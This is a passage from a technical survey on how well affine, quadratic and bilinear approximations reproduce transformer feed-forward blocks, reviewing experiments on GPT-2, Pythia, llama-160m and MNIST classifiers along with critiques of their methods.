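| Falcon-7B | 6.6 | 7.3 | 13.4 |
| Falcon2-11B | 5.2 | 5.9 | 11.4 |
| BLOOMZ-7B1 | 14.1 | 16.2 | 387 |
| GPT-2 XL | 17.4 | 39.9 | 313 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.9 | 11.1 | 11.1 |

At 80% compression, Falcon-7B still answers 61.7% of the LAMBADA questions correctly, while the two pruning methods in the comparison, which delete individual weights, score zero. GPT-2 XL does badly even at 70% compression, although replacing a single block in smaller GPT-2 models has little effect on their predictions.

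The method compresses OPT-6.7B with almost no loss because most of the model's units are off most of the time. OPT uses ReLU, and about 95% of the inputs to its activation functions are negative. ReLU outputs zero for these inputs, so a line at zero matches it exactly, and the fallback can compute the rest. The small loss is not due to the feed-forward blocks being linear, since units that fire this rarely are among the hardest to approximate as measured by linear $R^2$, as the Gaussian calculations showed.

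## What computation does the approximation miss?

The fit residual $\rho(x)$ depends only on the input, so one can try to approximate it too. If a few products of inputs explained most of it, a matrix plus those products would describe the block almost completely. But if it takes thousands of terms, or a different map for each kind of token, any simple formula will leave out much of what the block does.

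### Testing for a few strong products

Whipp tested the simplest possibility by adding the rank-16 bilinear term described earlier, a sum of 16 products, to the frozen affine map of each of the survey's 36 blocks. The median gain in held-out $R^2$ was under 0.01, and the largest was 0.13. The table shows the three blocks whose gains Whipp highlights and one typical failure.

| Block | Unexplained by the affine map | Gain from 16 products | Share of the fit residual recovered |
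|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m, block 2 | 0.34 | 0.126 | 37% |
| llama-160m, block 1 | 0.53 | 0.078 | 15% |
| Pythia-160m, block 7 | 0.22 | 0.036 | 16% |
| llama-160m, block 4 | 0.61 | 0.004 | 1% |

In GPT-2's most nonlinear blocks, where the affine map leaves more than 0.7 of the variance unexplained, the gain was at most 0.008. Across the 36 blocks, the correlation between the gain and the unexplained variance was 0.004. The gain would grow with the unexplained variance if products made up a fixed share of the fit residual in every block. Only Pythia-160m showed a moderate correlation (0.46), which came mainly from its blocks 1 and 2.

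Whipp concludes that the fit residual is mostly not "low-order multiplicative", and finds it notable that this holds even for llama-160m, whose gated blocks multiply two projections of the input by design. But each block's 3,072 hidden units each multiply their own pair of projections, so 16 products can replace only a small part of these multiplications.

### How much could 16 products have explained?

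The bilinear term combines its 16 products linearly, so its output can vary in only 16 directions. If a fit residual were exactly quadratic but had the same variance in all 768 output directions, the term could explain at most $16/768$, or 2.1%, of that variance. The median block in Whipp's survey leaves about 0.34 of its variance unexplained, so the gain would be at most 0.007. Whipp's median gain is about what we could expect even if every fit residual were purely quadratic. Real fit residuals probably vary more in some directions than in others, which would raise the limit, but nobody has measured by how much.

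Counting coefficients gives a similar impression, since the rank-16 term has only about one for every 6,000 in a full quadratic.

Training may also have limited the gains, because Whipp found the bilinear coefficients by gradient descent, which can converge very slowly on these inputs. Whipp checked the trained fits against the exact affine solution, but no exact solution exists for the products.

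A few strong products therefore probably don't account for most of what the affine map misses, except perhaps in Pythia's block 2. The experiment gives little evidence about quadratics with hundreds or thousands of products. Whipp suggests trying products of three or more inputs next, but it would be better to raise the rank first, because a cubic term of rank 16 would still have only 16 output directions. One could also replace each hidden unit's activation function with its own best quadratic, which would use the directions of all 3,072 units.

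### Adding a hidden layer instead

Whipp also compared products against a second layer. The two-layer replacement is a small feed-forward block with 768 hidden GELU units, a quarter as many as GPT-2's blocks have. Another version adds rank-16 products to both of the replacement's linear maps. The table gives held-out $R^2$ from runs with about 30,000 tokens per block.

| Block | Affine | Affine plus products | Two layers | Two layers plus products |
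|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, block 1 | 0.954 | 0.956 | 0.960 | 0.961 |
| GPT-2, block 10 | 0.736 | 0.746 | 0.768 | 0.768 |
| llama-160m, block 1 | 0.402 | 0.475 | 0.483 | 0.483 |
| llama-160m, block 10 | 0.527 | 0.539 | 0.585 | 0.588 |

Adding products to an approximation that already has a hidden layer improves the fit by at most 0.003. Whipp infers that the improvement over the affine map comes from the extra nonlinear layer rather than from multiplication.

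That inference is weaker than it seems, because an ordinary hidden layer can multiply too. Since $(a+b)^2 - (a-b)^2 = 4ab$, a few roughly quadratic units can compute a product. Whipp's measurements suggest that the GELU layer does something similar. Whipp tested how much the output depends on combinations of inputs by blanking out two halves of the input separately and together. On a scale where an affine map scores 0, the map with products scored about 0.31 and the two-layer network about 0.90. The comparison shows that explicit products are redundant once there is a hidden layer, but the block may still compute products.

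The products also look better if one accounts for the number of coefficients. In block 1 of llama-160m, they achieve nine-tenths of the two-layer network's gain with a sixteenth of the additional coefficients. In the two blocks numbered 10, they achieve only a fifth to a third of the network's gain.

Neither products nor a hidden layer brings the approximation close to a complete fit. In GPT-2's block 10, the two-layer network recovers only 12% of what the affine map misses, although a network of the same form with 3,072 hidden units could match the block exactly. The missing computation must therefore involve many hidden units. The gains are also small in the two TinyLlama blocks, where products add at most 0.001 to $R^2$ and a hidden layer raises it from below 0.1 to only 0.09 in one block and 0.25 in the other.

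### Rare units, many products or switching

One possible reason for a fit residual that involves many hidden units is that many of the units rarely fire. With Gaussian inputs, even a full quadratic explains only 35% of the variance of a ReLU unit whose average input is two standard deviations below the bend. If such units dominated a block, adding more products would not help much, and a useful polynomial would need a high degree.

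Alternatively, most units may receive inputs near the bend, where a quadratic fits them very well, but each unit may respond to a different direction in the input space. The fit residual would then be almost entirely quadratic, but it would consist of thousands of weak products that no rank-16 term could capture.

Finally, the block may switch between simpler functions. In a block with ReLU, the map is exactly affine as long as the same units stay on. Its matrix is $W_2\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,W_1$, where $s$ has a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. A token with a different set of active units gets a different matrix, and a single affine fit cannot match them all. For example, suppose a block outputs $x$ when another input $z$ is positive and $-x$ when it is negative, where $x$ and $z$ are independent standard normal variables. Two matrices and a switch on the sign of $z$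 reproduce this block exactly, but the best affine approximation is zero, and adding the product $xz$ explains only 64% of the variance.

These accounts overlap, since a unit that rarely fires is a kind of switch. Gated blocks may combine switching with products. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that a strongly active gated unit approximately computes the product of its two projections. A gated block may therefore use thousands of products across all tokens, but only a few on any one token.

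### Do ordinary blocks contain hidden experts?

A mixture of experts is a layer with many small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Many recent language models use such layers because they can hold many parameters while using only a few at a time. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) proposes that ordinary feed-forward blocks acquire a similar structure during training, so that a mixture with far fewer active units can imitate them.

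Earlier research suggests that each of a model's activation vectors is roughly a sum of a few directions from a long list of nearly perpendicular ones. If so, the router can identify the few directions present in a token's vector and activate only the experts that handle them. Boix-Adsera proves that, for such inputs, a mixture with one hidden unit per expert can closely approximate any linear function, and extends the result to some polynomials. With Gaussian inputs, this fails even for the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. A mixture that activates fewer than half as many hidden units as there are input dimensions always leaves a substantial error, unless the number of possible combinations of experts is enormous.

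To test the hypothesis, Boix-Adsera trained small networks to imitate the middle feed-forward block of Pythia-70M, Gemma 3 270M and Pythia-410M. Some of these networks were ordinary feed-forward blocks with fewer hidden units. Others were mixtures of 10,000 or 100,000 experts, each a single hidden unit, plus a small ordinary network that was always active. The training set contained about 4 million token vectors from Wikipedia text, and the test set about 200,000.

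In some cases the mixtures matched the ordinary networks with an eighth as many active units. For Pythia-70M, a mixture with 256 active units left 2.3% of the variance unexplained. Boix-Adsera then repeated the experiment on the same blocks, using Gaussian inputs with the mean and covariance of the real ones, and the mixtures lost nearly all of their advantage. The advantage must therefore depend on structure in the real inputs that the mean and covariance don't capture. The polynomials that Belrose and Rigg derive for a single Gaussian can't reflect that structure.

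However, the experiment doesn't show that switching explains the fit residual. By Boix-Adsera's theorem, a mixture has the same kind of advantage in imitating a purely linear function if the inputs are sparse. An ordinary network with 256 hidden units can't reproduce a general matrix with 512 inputs, because its output depends on at most 256 directions in the input. Boix-Adsera scored the networks on the block's whole output and gave none of them an affine path, so the mixtures may have won partly by imitating the linear part more efficiently. To test whether switching explains the nonlinear part, one would subtract the best affine map and then compare the two kinds of network on what remains.

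The mixtures are simpler only in that they use few units at a time. With 100,000 experts and vectors of length 512, the experts alone have about 102 million weights, roughly 50 times as many as the block in Pythia-70M.

### Other evidence for switching

Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, a preliminary report, imitated the middle feed-forward block of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, with

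$$\hat g(x) = \sum_t \varphi(e_t\cdot x - b_t)\,U_tV_t\,x.$$

Each term applies a low-rank matrix $U_tV_t$ to the input, and a gate turns it on for only some tokens. One such matrix was active on full stops and another on Spanish text. For a given number of active parts, this approximation had a lower error than transcoders, even ones trained with 1,024 times as much computation. In a smaller model, the approximation's local slopes were also closer to those of the original block. Counting active parts favors this approximation, though, because an active matrix can have a rank of up to 512, while an active transcoder unit has a rank of 1. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) independently proposes a similar replacement, in which the matrices have full rank but share many of their parameters.

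Shabalin and Piotrowski found that few hidden units matter for a single token. In Gemma 3 4B, they kept only the most active units, typically about 50 per token, and applied one trained matrix to them. The model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with transcoders, although this approximation missed more of the block's variance. Adding terms reduced the missing variance but did not bring the predictions closer. The comparison probably favours their matrix, because they trained it partly on the same measure of closeness. Still, much of what a sparse approximation misses seems to have little influence on the next token.

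A language model can also be designed to rely on switching from the start. In *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, Schug (2026) replaced every feed-forward block with a large pool of hidden units without activation functions, and a router picks eight of them at a time. With the same training compute, these models performed about as well as or better than models with standard feed-forward blocks. In models with 1.2 billion parameters, adding an activation function to the units worsened perplexity from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1.

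Schug infers that selecting units provides enough nonlinearity by itself. But the router also multiplies each selected unit by a score that depends on the input, so the layer's output is a sum of products, not a linear function, even while the same eight units stay selected. The experiment shows that selection and multiplication together provide enough nonlinearity, but not how much each contributes. It also tested models designed to work this way, so it can't show that an ordinary block does the same.

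### On which tokens does the missing part matter?

Whatever the form of the fit residual, it may affect predictions on only a few tokens. Balogh measured this by comparing the loss on each token with and without an affine replacement:

$$\delta = L_{\text{affine}} - L_{\text{original}}.$$

For block 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median of $\delta$ is 0.003, so the replacement makes practically no difference on a typical token. The 95th percentile is 0.45, so on one token in twenty the probability of the actual next token drops by more than a third. Balogh estimates that $\delta$ is within 0.05 of zero for about 90% of tokens and describes the block's computation on them as near-linear.

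The data don't fully support that description, because $\delta$ is also close to zero when the next word is obvious or when the block contributes little.

The affine map must also do much better than the original block on some tokens. The 5% of tokens with the largest $\delta$ add at least $0.05 \times 0.45 \approx 0.023$ to its average. But replacing this block raises perplexity by about 2%, which corresponds to an average $\delta$ of about 0.02 over all tokens, so increases and decreases in loss must roughly cancel on the other 95%.

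Much of this variation is probably due to chance. When the model's probabilities are right for the text, the average of $\delta$ is the KL divergence $D$, and for small changes the variance of $\delta$ is about $2D$. With $D = 0.02$, the standard deviation is 0.2, ten times the average. The same approximation error can therefore raise or lower the loss by a large amount, depending on which token comes next. Recording the KL divergence for each token instead would remove this source of noise.

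### Choosing tokens with a gate

Balogh's gate is meant to predict which tokens do not need the original block. It is a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the block's input coordinates and converts it into a probability. For input vectors of length 1,024, it has only 1,025 parameters. Balogh usually labelled tokens with $\delta$ at or below the median as safe for the affine map and the rest as needing the original block, then trained the gate on these labels. During evaluation, a token goes through the affine map if the gate's predicted probability that it is safe is above one half.

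The gate is only slightly better than guessing at telling safe tokens from unsafe ones. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random safe token above a random unsafe one, was between 0.54 and 0.61, where guessing gives 0.5. Gates with up to 24,000 parameters did no better. This is partly because of how the tokens are labeled. Since the median is 0.003, many tokens count as needing the original block even though the affine map would do almost no harm on them. The AUC is therefore a poor measure of whether the gate recognizes the few tokens on which the affine map would do much more harm.

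In GPT-2 models, the gates sent 25% to 56% of tokens down the affine path while raising perplexity by less than 1%. The average in GPT-2 Medium was 39.9%, which would reduce the computation in its feed-forward blocks by about 35%.

Most of this saving doesn't depend on choosing the right tokens. If replacing a block for all tokens raises perplexity by 2%, replacing it for a random 40% of them raises it by about 0.8%. A gate should therefore be compared with random selection at the same rate. Balogh doesn't make this comparison, but it can be made from his figures for block 0 of four models. The figures for random selection are estimates that hold only if the loss rises in proportion to the share of tokens replaced.

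| Model | Rise in perplexity, all tokens | Share the gate selects | Rise with random selection | Rise with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 1.77% | 53.5% | 0.9% | 0.43% |
| Pythia-160m | 16.9% | 18.0% | 2.9% | 1.57% |
| Pythia-410m | 9.5% | 34.9% | 3.2% | 1.29% |
| Pythia-1B | 27.1% | 8.2% | 2.0% | 0.13% |

The gates do better than chance in all four models, and in Pythia-1B they avoid over 90% of the expected harm. Balogh reports the best of several gates for each block, so chance may explain some of the advantage, but probably not an advantage that large. A weak classifier can be useful because it only has to lower the average harm for the tokens it selects.

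### The explanation by word type

In GPT-2 Medium, the direction that the gate reads correlated at 0.18 to 0.62 with whether a token was a function word, such as "the" or "of". Balogh at first took this as evidence that function words need nonlinear processing while content words, such as nouns and verbs, do not.

To test whether the need for nonlinearity depends on particular words, he listed 221 tokens whose average $\delta$ at block 12 exceeded 0.05 in one set of Wikipedia articles. He then measured $\delta$ for the same tokens in other Wikipedia articles and in LAMBADA's passages from novels.

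| New text | Listed tokens found | Still above 0.05 | Correlation with the original averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other Wikipedia articles | 149 | 47 | 0.04 |
| Fiction (LAMBADA) | 100 | 22 | −0.06 |

In the other Wikipedia articles, 40 of the 149 tokens had a negative average, so the affine map did better on them than the original block. In fiction, the average for "side" fell from 0.42 to 0.08, and the average for "on" fell from 0.37 to 0.06. Balogh tried to predict $\delta$ for individual tokens from 13 features, including word frequency, part of speech and position, but these explained only between 0.2% and 1.3% of the variance. He withdrew the function-word explanation and concluded that the need for nonlinearity depends on context and can't be predicted from the token.

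The lists clearly failed, but the way their tokens were selected made poor results inevitable. Some tokens qualified with only ten observations. If individual values of $\delta$ have a standard deviation of roughly 0.25, an average of ten has a standard error of about 0.08, which is larger than the threshold of 0.05. Many tokens must therefore have qualified by chance, and their averages would be lower on any new text. Selecting only tokens with high averages also narrows the range of those averages, which tends to lower the correlation.

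Weak prediction of $\delta$ for individual tokens doesn't rule out a clear difference in averages between word types either. Suppose that half of all tokens are function words with an average $\delta$ of 0.03, and that the other tokens average 0.01. If $\delta$ has a standard deviation of 0.25 across all tokens, its correlation with word type would be only 0.04, despite the threefold difference in averages. Balogh did find that content words had a higher average $\delta$ than punctuation at every depth.

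His comparison of token and context has a similar problem. He trained one gate on the token's embedding, the vector the model assigns to the token before any processing, and another on the rest of the block's input.

| Block of GPT-2 Medium | Full input | Embedding only | Rest of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.536 | 0.533 | 0.538 |
| 12 | 0.579 | 0.568 | 0.575 |
| 23 | 0.609 | 0.567 | 0.605 |

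The embedding does nearly as well as the rest of the input in blocks 1 and 12, and only block 23 shows a clear difference, so these AUC values are weak evidence for Balogh's claim that context alone decides. The rest of the input also contains information about the token, because earlier layers write it into the residual stream. Balogh reports an average cosine of about −0.35 between the two parts, so one can partly infer the embedding from the rest.

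Pythia is a counterexample to the general claim. The input to its block 0 depends only on the current token, so a gate there amounts to a fixed list of tokens. Yet these gates did much better than random selection on Wikipedia text that Balogh had not used to train them. They may have learned which tokens appeared often enough for the affine map to fit them well, rather than which ones need nonlinearity, but either way, token identity was enough for a useful choice.

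### What a direction represents

The function-word explanation failed because it relied on Balogh's finding that the gate's direction correlates with a category of words. The direction predicts $\delta$ only weakly, so even a perfect correlation with function words would not have shown that they need the original block. Showing that would require comparing the average $\delta$ of function words with that of other words, on more than one collection of text. The same problem applies to interpretability research more widely, and Balogh recommends such tests on new text as standard practice for any claim about what a direction or feature represents.

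Researchers can also name a hidden unit too early if they look only at the examples that activate it most strongly, because those examples often share an obvious theme. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that, judged by such examples, the units in Gemma 3 4B seemed about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but they did noticeably worse when the examples came from their whole range of activation. A name based on the strongest examples may therefore be wrong for most of the tokens on which a unit is active.

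A high classification score can also mislead. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the single hidden unit that best detected each phrase had an average AUC of 0.988. But the text that activated each of these units most strongly almost never contained the phrase, whereas for transcoder features chosen in the same way, it did in 75.6% of cases.

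## What can a good approximation reveal about a network?

Researchers can also learn what a block responds to from the coefficients of an approximation, without choosing examples of text that activate the block. If the approximation is a matrix, they can analyze it with ordinary linear algebra. How much this reveals about the block depends on how closely the approximation fits. The clearest results so far come from small image classifiers and from blocks that researchers designed to be quadratic.

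### Reading the coefficients

Singular value decomposition writes an affine map's matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$Ax = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(q_i\cdot x)\,p_i.$$

Each part measures how much of the input lies along a direction $q_i$, multiplies that amount by $\sigma_i$, and adds the result to the output along a direction $p_i$. In an image classifier, $q_i$ has one entry per pixel, so one can display it as a picture. In a language model, one can compare $p_i$ with the vectors that turn the residual stream into next-token scores. *Beyond Components* (2025) uses singular vectors to analyze a transformer's own weights, with the biases added as an extra row. It must treat a feed-forward block's two matrices separately because the activation function comes between them, whereas a fitted affine map replaces both with a single matrix.

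A quadratic approximation has a matrix $Q$ for each output. Since $x_1x_2$ and $x_2x_1$ are the same product, only the sum of their two coefficients matters, and one can split it equally to make $Q$ symmetric. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $v_i$ with real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and

$$x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot x)^2.$$

Each $v_i$ is a pattern in the input. A strong match raises the output if $\lambda_i$ is positive and lowers it if $\lambda_i$ is negative. The match is squared, so an input exactly opposite to the pattern has the same effect as one that matches it.

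Take the product of two inputs, $x_1x_2$. Its matrix has zeros on the diagonal and $\tfrac12$ in the other two places. The eigenvalues are $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, with eigenvectors along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, which gives

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2.$$

If one input is 1 and the other is 0, the two squares cancel. If both are 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. For inputs of 0 or 1, the product is therefore a logical AND, and it appears as a pair of eigenvalues of equal size and opposite sign.

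The example also shows a weakness of this reading, which is that eigenvectors depend on the scale of the coordinates. The same product equals $\tfrac12(x_1+\tfrac12x_2)^2 - \tfrac12(x_1-\tfrac12x_2)^2$, and these patterns would be the eigenvectors if we measured $x_2$ in units twice as large. This dependence is awkward in transformers, where some coordinates vary far more than others.

### Blocks that are quadratic by design

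A bilinear block is a gated block without the activation function:

$$g(x) = P\big((Wx)\odot(Vx)\big).$$

A bilinear block is already quadratic, so it needs no fit. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed using such blocks because they are easier to analyse. An ordinary hidden unit's output is its weighted sum $z$ multiplied by a factor $\varphi(z)/z$, which is 1 or 0 for ReLU. Explaining what determines this factor requires computing the activation function, which is the step that needed explaining. In a bilinear block, the factor is another weighted sum of the inputs, so researchers can trace each output to pairs of input features. Sharkey hoped that researchers could understand how a network builds its features from such pairs instead of listing a possibly enormous number of features, but presented this part as speculative.

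In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Their classifier had a single bilinear block, and they computed one matrix $Q$ for each digit's score. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues per digit were large. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors looked like its horizontal top stroke at slightly different heights, and the next two looked like its lower part. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. Retraining the network produced similar top eigenvectors, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

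Another test used a task with a known answer. The network had to answer "true" if an image resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or its negative, in which black and white are swapped. The decomposition produced one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector looked like the target. Because the eigenvector's contribution is a square, it responds to both the picture and its negative, as the task requires.

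In networks trained without added noise, the eigenvectors put weight on pixels near the image's edge that are almost never active. This is a sign of overfitting, and Pearce and colleagues could see it in the weights without running any images through the network. They used such patterns to build masks that made the network misclassify images. The masks caused more errors than the same pixel values in random order, so the patterns affect the network's output.

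### A product in a language model

A language model's internal vectors cannot be displayed as images, so Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to describe the inputs and outputs of its blocks. A sparse autoencoder is a wide network that learns a long list of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Features often correspond to recognizable topics or kinds of words.

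A six-layer model trained on simple children's stories has an output feature that is active on words like "not" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely next. Its strongest interactions pair negation features with features that favour negative words. Neither kind has much effect alone, as in the AND example. The matrix of these interactions has two eigenvalues far larger than the rest, 0.62 and −0.66, which is close to the pattern a single product would produce.

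These two eigenvectors predict the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 on tokens where the feature is active. Squaring these correlations gives only 44% and 58% of the variance, in an example that Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked. In a broader test on three models, two eigenvectors predicted most features' activations with a correlation above 0.75, counting only tokens where the feature was active.

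How simple the features look also depends on how long the autoencoder is trained. When Pearce and colleagues trained one 16 times as long for the same block, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although the reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. Complicated interactions may therefore come from a poor choice of features rather than from the block.

### The price of leaving out the activation function

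Bilinear blocks are useful in language models only if they don't make predictions much worse, and in some experiments the difference was small. In models with about 30 million parameters, Pearce and colleagues measured a loss of 1.337 with bilinear blocks and 1.321 with SwiGLU after the same number of passes through the data. With the same training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. The forum post *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant* reports that, at about 500 million parameters, the two designs needed practically the same amount of training to reach a loss of 3.0. Also replacing attention with a polynomial version required about 4% more data. The same post found much larger disadvantages in smaller models, which its author attributes to training settings tuned for the standard design. All of these models are much smaller than current commercial ones.

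*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that deployed models still use gated blocks with an activation function, and concludes that anyone who wants a bilinear block has to train a model from scratch. Pearce and colleagues found a possible way around this. They fine-tuned TinyLlama while gradually changing its activation function from SiLU to a straight line, using

$$\mathrm{Swish}_\beta(z) = z\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta z).$$

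At $\beta = 1$ this is SiLU, and at $\beta = 0$ it is $z/2$. They lowered $\beta$ to zero over 120 million tokens and trained for another 280 million. The final loss was about 0.05 higher (about 5% higher perplexity) than that of a model fine-tuned the same way with its activation function unchanged.

This experiment shows only that TinyLlama can adapt with a modest loss in performance, because fine-tuning changed the model, as it did in the experiments that removed GPT-2's normalization. The result therefore doesn't support the experiment's heading, "Your transformer is secretly bilinear". Testing whether TinyLlama's original blocks were nearly quadratic would require fitting quadratics to them and measuring the error before any retraining.

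The difference matters for what the eigenvectors can prove. In a block that is quadratic by design, the formula holds for every possible input. Even the error from dropping the smaller eigenvalues has a limit that one can calculate from the weights. If $\lambda_{r+1}$ is the largest eigenvalue left out, ignoring its sign, the error is at most

$$|\lambda_{r+1}|\,\lVert x\rVert^2.$$

The limit may be loose, but it holds for untested inputs. A quadratic fitted to an ordinary block has no such guarantee, because its coefficients don't indicate how far the block departs from the quadratic.

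### Removing directions from images of digits

The MNIST experiments of Belrose and Rigg concern this less certain case, because their network had ordinary ReLU units. Their quadratics scored over 95% on artificial digits, which they drew from a Gaussian mixture that matched the mean and covariance of each class. People find such digits hard to tell from real ones. The high score is weaker evidence about training than it may seem, since a single ReLU unit with centred Gaussian inputs already reaches 0.97.

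Their removal experiment is more informative. The affine map has ten outputs, so its singular value decomposition contains only ten input directions among the 784 dimensions of an image. Belrose and Rigg removed the first $k$ of them from every test image,

$$x \;\rightarrow\; x - \sum_{i=1}^{k}(q_i\cdot x)\,q_i,$$

and gave the altered images to the original network. After they removed four directions, its accuracy was below 50%. After they removed all ten, it did about as well as random guessing, although people could still read the digits.

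This is causal evidence, which a good fit alone does not provide. Suppose a network's output is $|x_1|$, and a second input $x_2$ is always close to $|x_1|$ in the data. An affine fit will put nearly all its weight on $x_2$, even though the network ignores it. Removing $x_2$ would then ruin the approximation but leave the network's output unchanged. Belrose and Rigg found instead that the network and its approximations lost accuracy together, so the network must depend on at least some of the directions the affine map identified.

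The experiment doesn't show that the network uses those directions linearly. Removing them would do just as much harm if the network's outputs were complicated functions of the same ten measurements. The affine map's collapse isn't evidence either, because without its ten directions the map gives the same output for every image.

Another control would help separate the network from its training data. One could train a linear classifier on the digits' labels, without using the network, and remove that classifier's ten directions instead. This might do nearly as much harm, because changes to an image that fool one classifier often fool others. If it did, the original directions would mainly reflect which pixels distinguish the digits, not anything particular to the network.

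MNIST is also an unusually favourable case. A linear classifier gets about nine digits in ten right, a Gaussian mixture approximates the images well, and a network with one hidden layer takes the pixels directly as input. A feed-forward block in a transformer has hundreds or thousands of outputs, and other blocks have already transformed its inputs. The experiment shows that the method can work, but it gives little reason to expect 95% in a language model. One could repeat the removal test in a language model by deleting directions from a single block's input and comparing the harm with that from deleting random directions of the same variance.

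### How the fit changes during training

Belrose and Rigg also fitted affine and quadratic functions to copies of the network saved at different points in training. The affine map's FVU began to rise sharply between steps 500 and 1,000 and kept rising until about step 4,000, while the quadratic's FVU hardly changed. Since the quadratic includes an affine part, the difference between the two FVUs is the additional share of variance explained by products of pixels. That share must have grown during this period, which Belrose and Rigg describe as a quadratic phase of training.

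The researchers expected the network to be nearly affine at first, then to become too complex for an affine approximation and later for a quadratic one. The results only partly matched this. Both approximations became more accurate in the first few hundred training steps, so by this measure the network was getting simpler. This early improvement disappears when they compare predicted probabilities using KL divergence instead of FVU. The quadratic approximation also still fitted well at the end of training.

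In a longer run, the coefficients for the digit 3 looked most like a 3 between steps 4,096 and 16,384. In the main run, the affine fit had already become much worse by then, so a recognizable picture does not mean the fit is close.

Earlier work also found that networks resemble simple functions early in training and become more complex later. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, compared a network during training with simpler classifiers trained on the same images. Early on, a simple classifier could account for nearly everything the network got right. Later, the network improved on that classifier while keeping what the two had in common. They said the right measure of complexity was unclear, and used the number of layers in the simpler classifiers. The degree of the best-fitting polynomial is a more explicit measure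 that one can apply directly to the network's outputs.

Other researchers have studied which statistics of the data a network uses. According to *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022), networks first use differences between the average images of the classes, then differences in covariance, and only later more complicated statistics. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested this with artificial images that match the real ones only in their low-order statistics. Networks learned to classify these images early in training and then lost the ability. They may have come to rely on details that the artificial images lack, without forgetting anything about real images.

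Gaussian classes illustrate how the two kinds of complexity are related. If two classes differ only in their means, the best function for telling them apart is affine. If their covariances differ too, the best function is quadratic. A network that learns means before covariances should therefore be close to affine at first and close to quadratic later, as Belrose and Rigg's network was. The link isn't strict, because a network can use covariances without computing an exact quadratic.

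*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) finds a similar order in networks that learn to generate images by removing noise, so the pattern is not specific to classifiers. Its cause is less clear. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, suggests that networks may prefer patterns that occur often, many of which happen to be explained by low-order statistics, rather than preferring low-order statistics themselves. Belrose and Rigg's curves are compatible with either explanation.

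### Linear links between sparse features

A block that no affine map fits well may still look linear in terms of sparse features. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained one sparse autoencoder on the input of a feed-forward block and another on its output. They studied the function from the active input features to the active output features. With 32 features active on each side, a token has at most 1,024 connections between them. An extra term in the training loss favoured features for which most of these connections are weak.

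They tested blocks from Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters and report that the function between the features is approximately linear. This seems to contradict the low linear $R^2$ of many transformer blocks, but the two findings are compatible. The earlier example $|z|$, whose best affine fit is a constant for symmetric inputs, shows why. Describe $z$ with two features, $s_+$ for its size when it is positive and $s_-$ for its size when it is negative. Then

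$$z = s_+ - s_-, \qquad |z| = s_+ + s_-,$$

and the second function is exactly linear in the features. The nonlinearity has moved into the step that decides which feature is active.

The links between sparse features can be easy to read, for example when one output feature adds up several input features, even though the block as a whole remains strongly nonlinear. A complete explanation would also have to cover how the autoencoder chooses the input features. Farnik and colleagues selected features partly for their sparse connections, so their result may not hold for other descriptions of the block. When they gave the models random weights, the connections were much less sparse, which suggests that training creates at least some of this structure.

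### Quadratic fits to transformer blocks

Belrose and Rigg propose applying their method to transformers. A quadratic approximation of a block with $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs would give $d^2$ eigenvectors, or 589,824 at $d = 768$. Because there are far more eigenvectors than dimensions, they could perhaps separate concepts that share dimensions, as sparse features do. The Gaussian formula gives the matrix for any one output direction, and finding its eigenvectors is quick, so computation is not the main obstacle.

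Nobody seems to have published such a reading yet. The studies from 2026 that fit products to trained transformer blocks mostly measure how good the fit is, and the results are discouraging. Whipp's bilinear terms added little to the affine fits, but they were too small to show whether quadratics with many products would help. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh fitted polynomials of degree two to seven to the fit residual of GPT-2 Small's feed-forward blocks. On the tokens with the largest residuals, the polynomials explained at most 6% of the residual's variance in block 9 and 26% in block 11. Fitting separate polynomials to clusters of similar tokens in block 9 did no better. The best result was for paragraph breaks in block 11, where a cubic explained 45% of the variance.

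Balogh concludes that polynomials fail because the block makes discrete decisions. His experiment can't establish this for quadratics of the full input, because he reduced the 768 input coordinates to 50 principal components. These hold over 95% of the variance, but products of the remaining directions may still matter. His test of higher degrees is even weaker. A full polynomial of degree four in 50 variables has 316,251 coefficients for each output, and he fitted on at most 70,000 tokens. With so little data, one would expect the fit to get worse at higher degrees, as it did in block 9, whatever the block computes.

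### What the coefficients leave out

An explanation of an approximation leaves out the residual, which can matter even when $R^2$ is high. Suppose a block's output is a linear function with variance 1, plus 10 whenever three particular features are present together. Each feature is independently present on one token in 20, so all three occur together on one token in 8,000. The best quadratic approximation has an $R^2$ of 0.99, but on tokens with all three features it predicts an increase of 1.4 instead of 10. Its eigenvectors would show a few weak interactions between pairs of features, but not the large jump.

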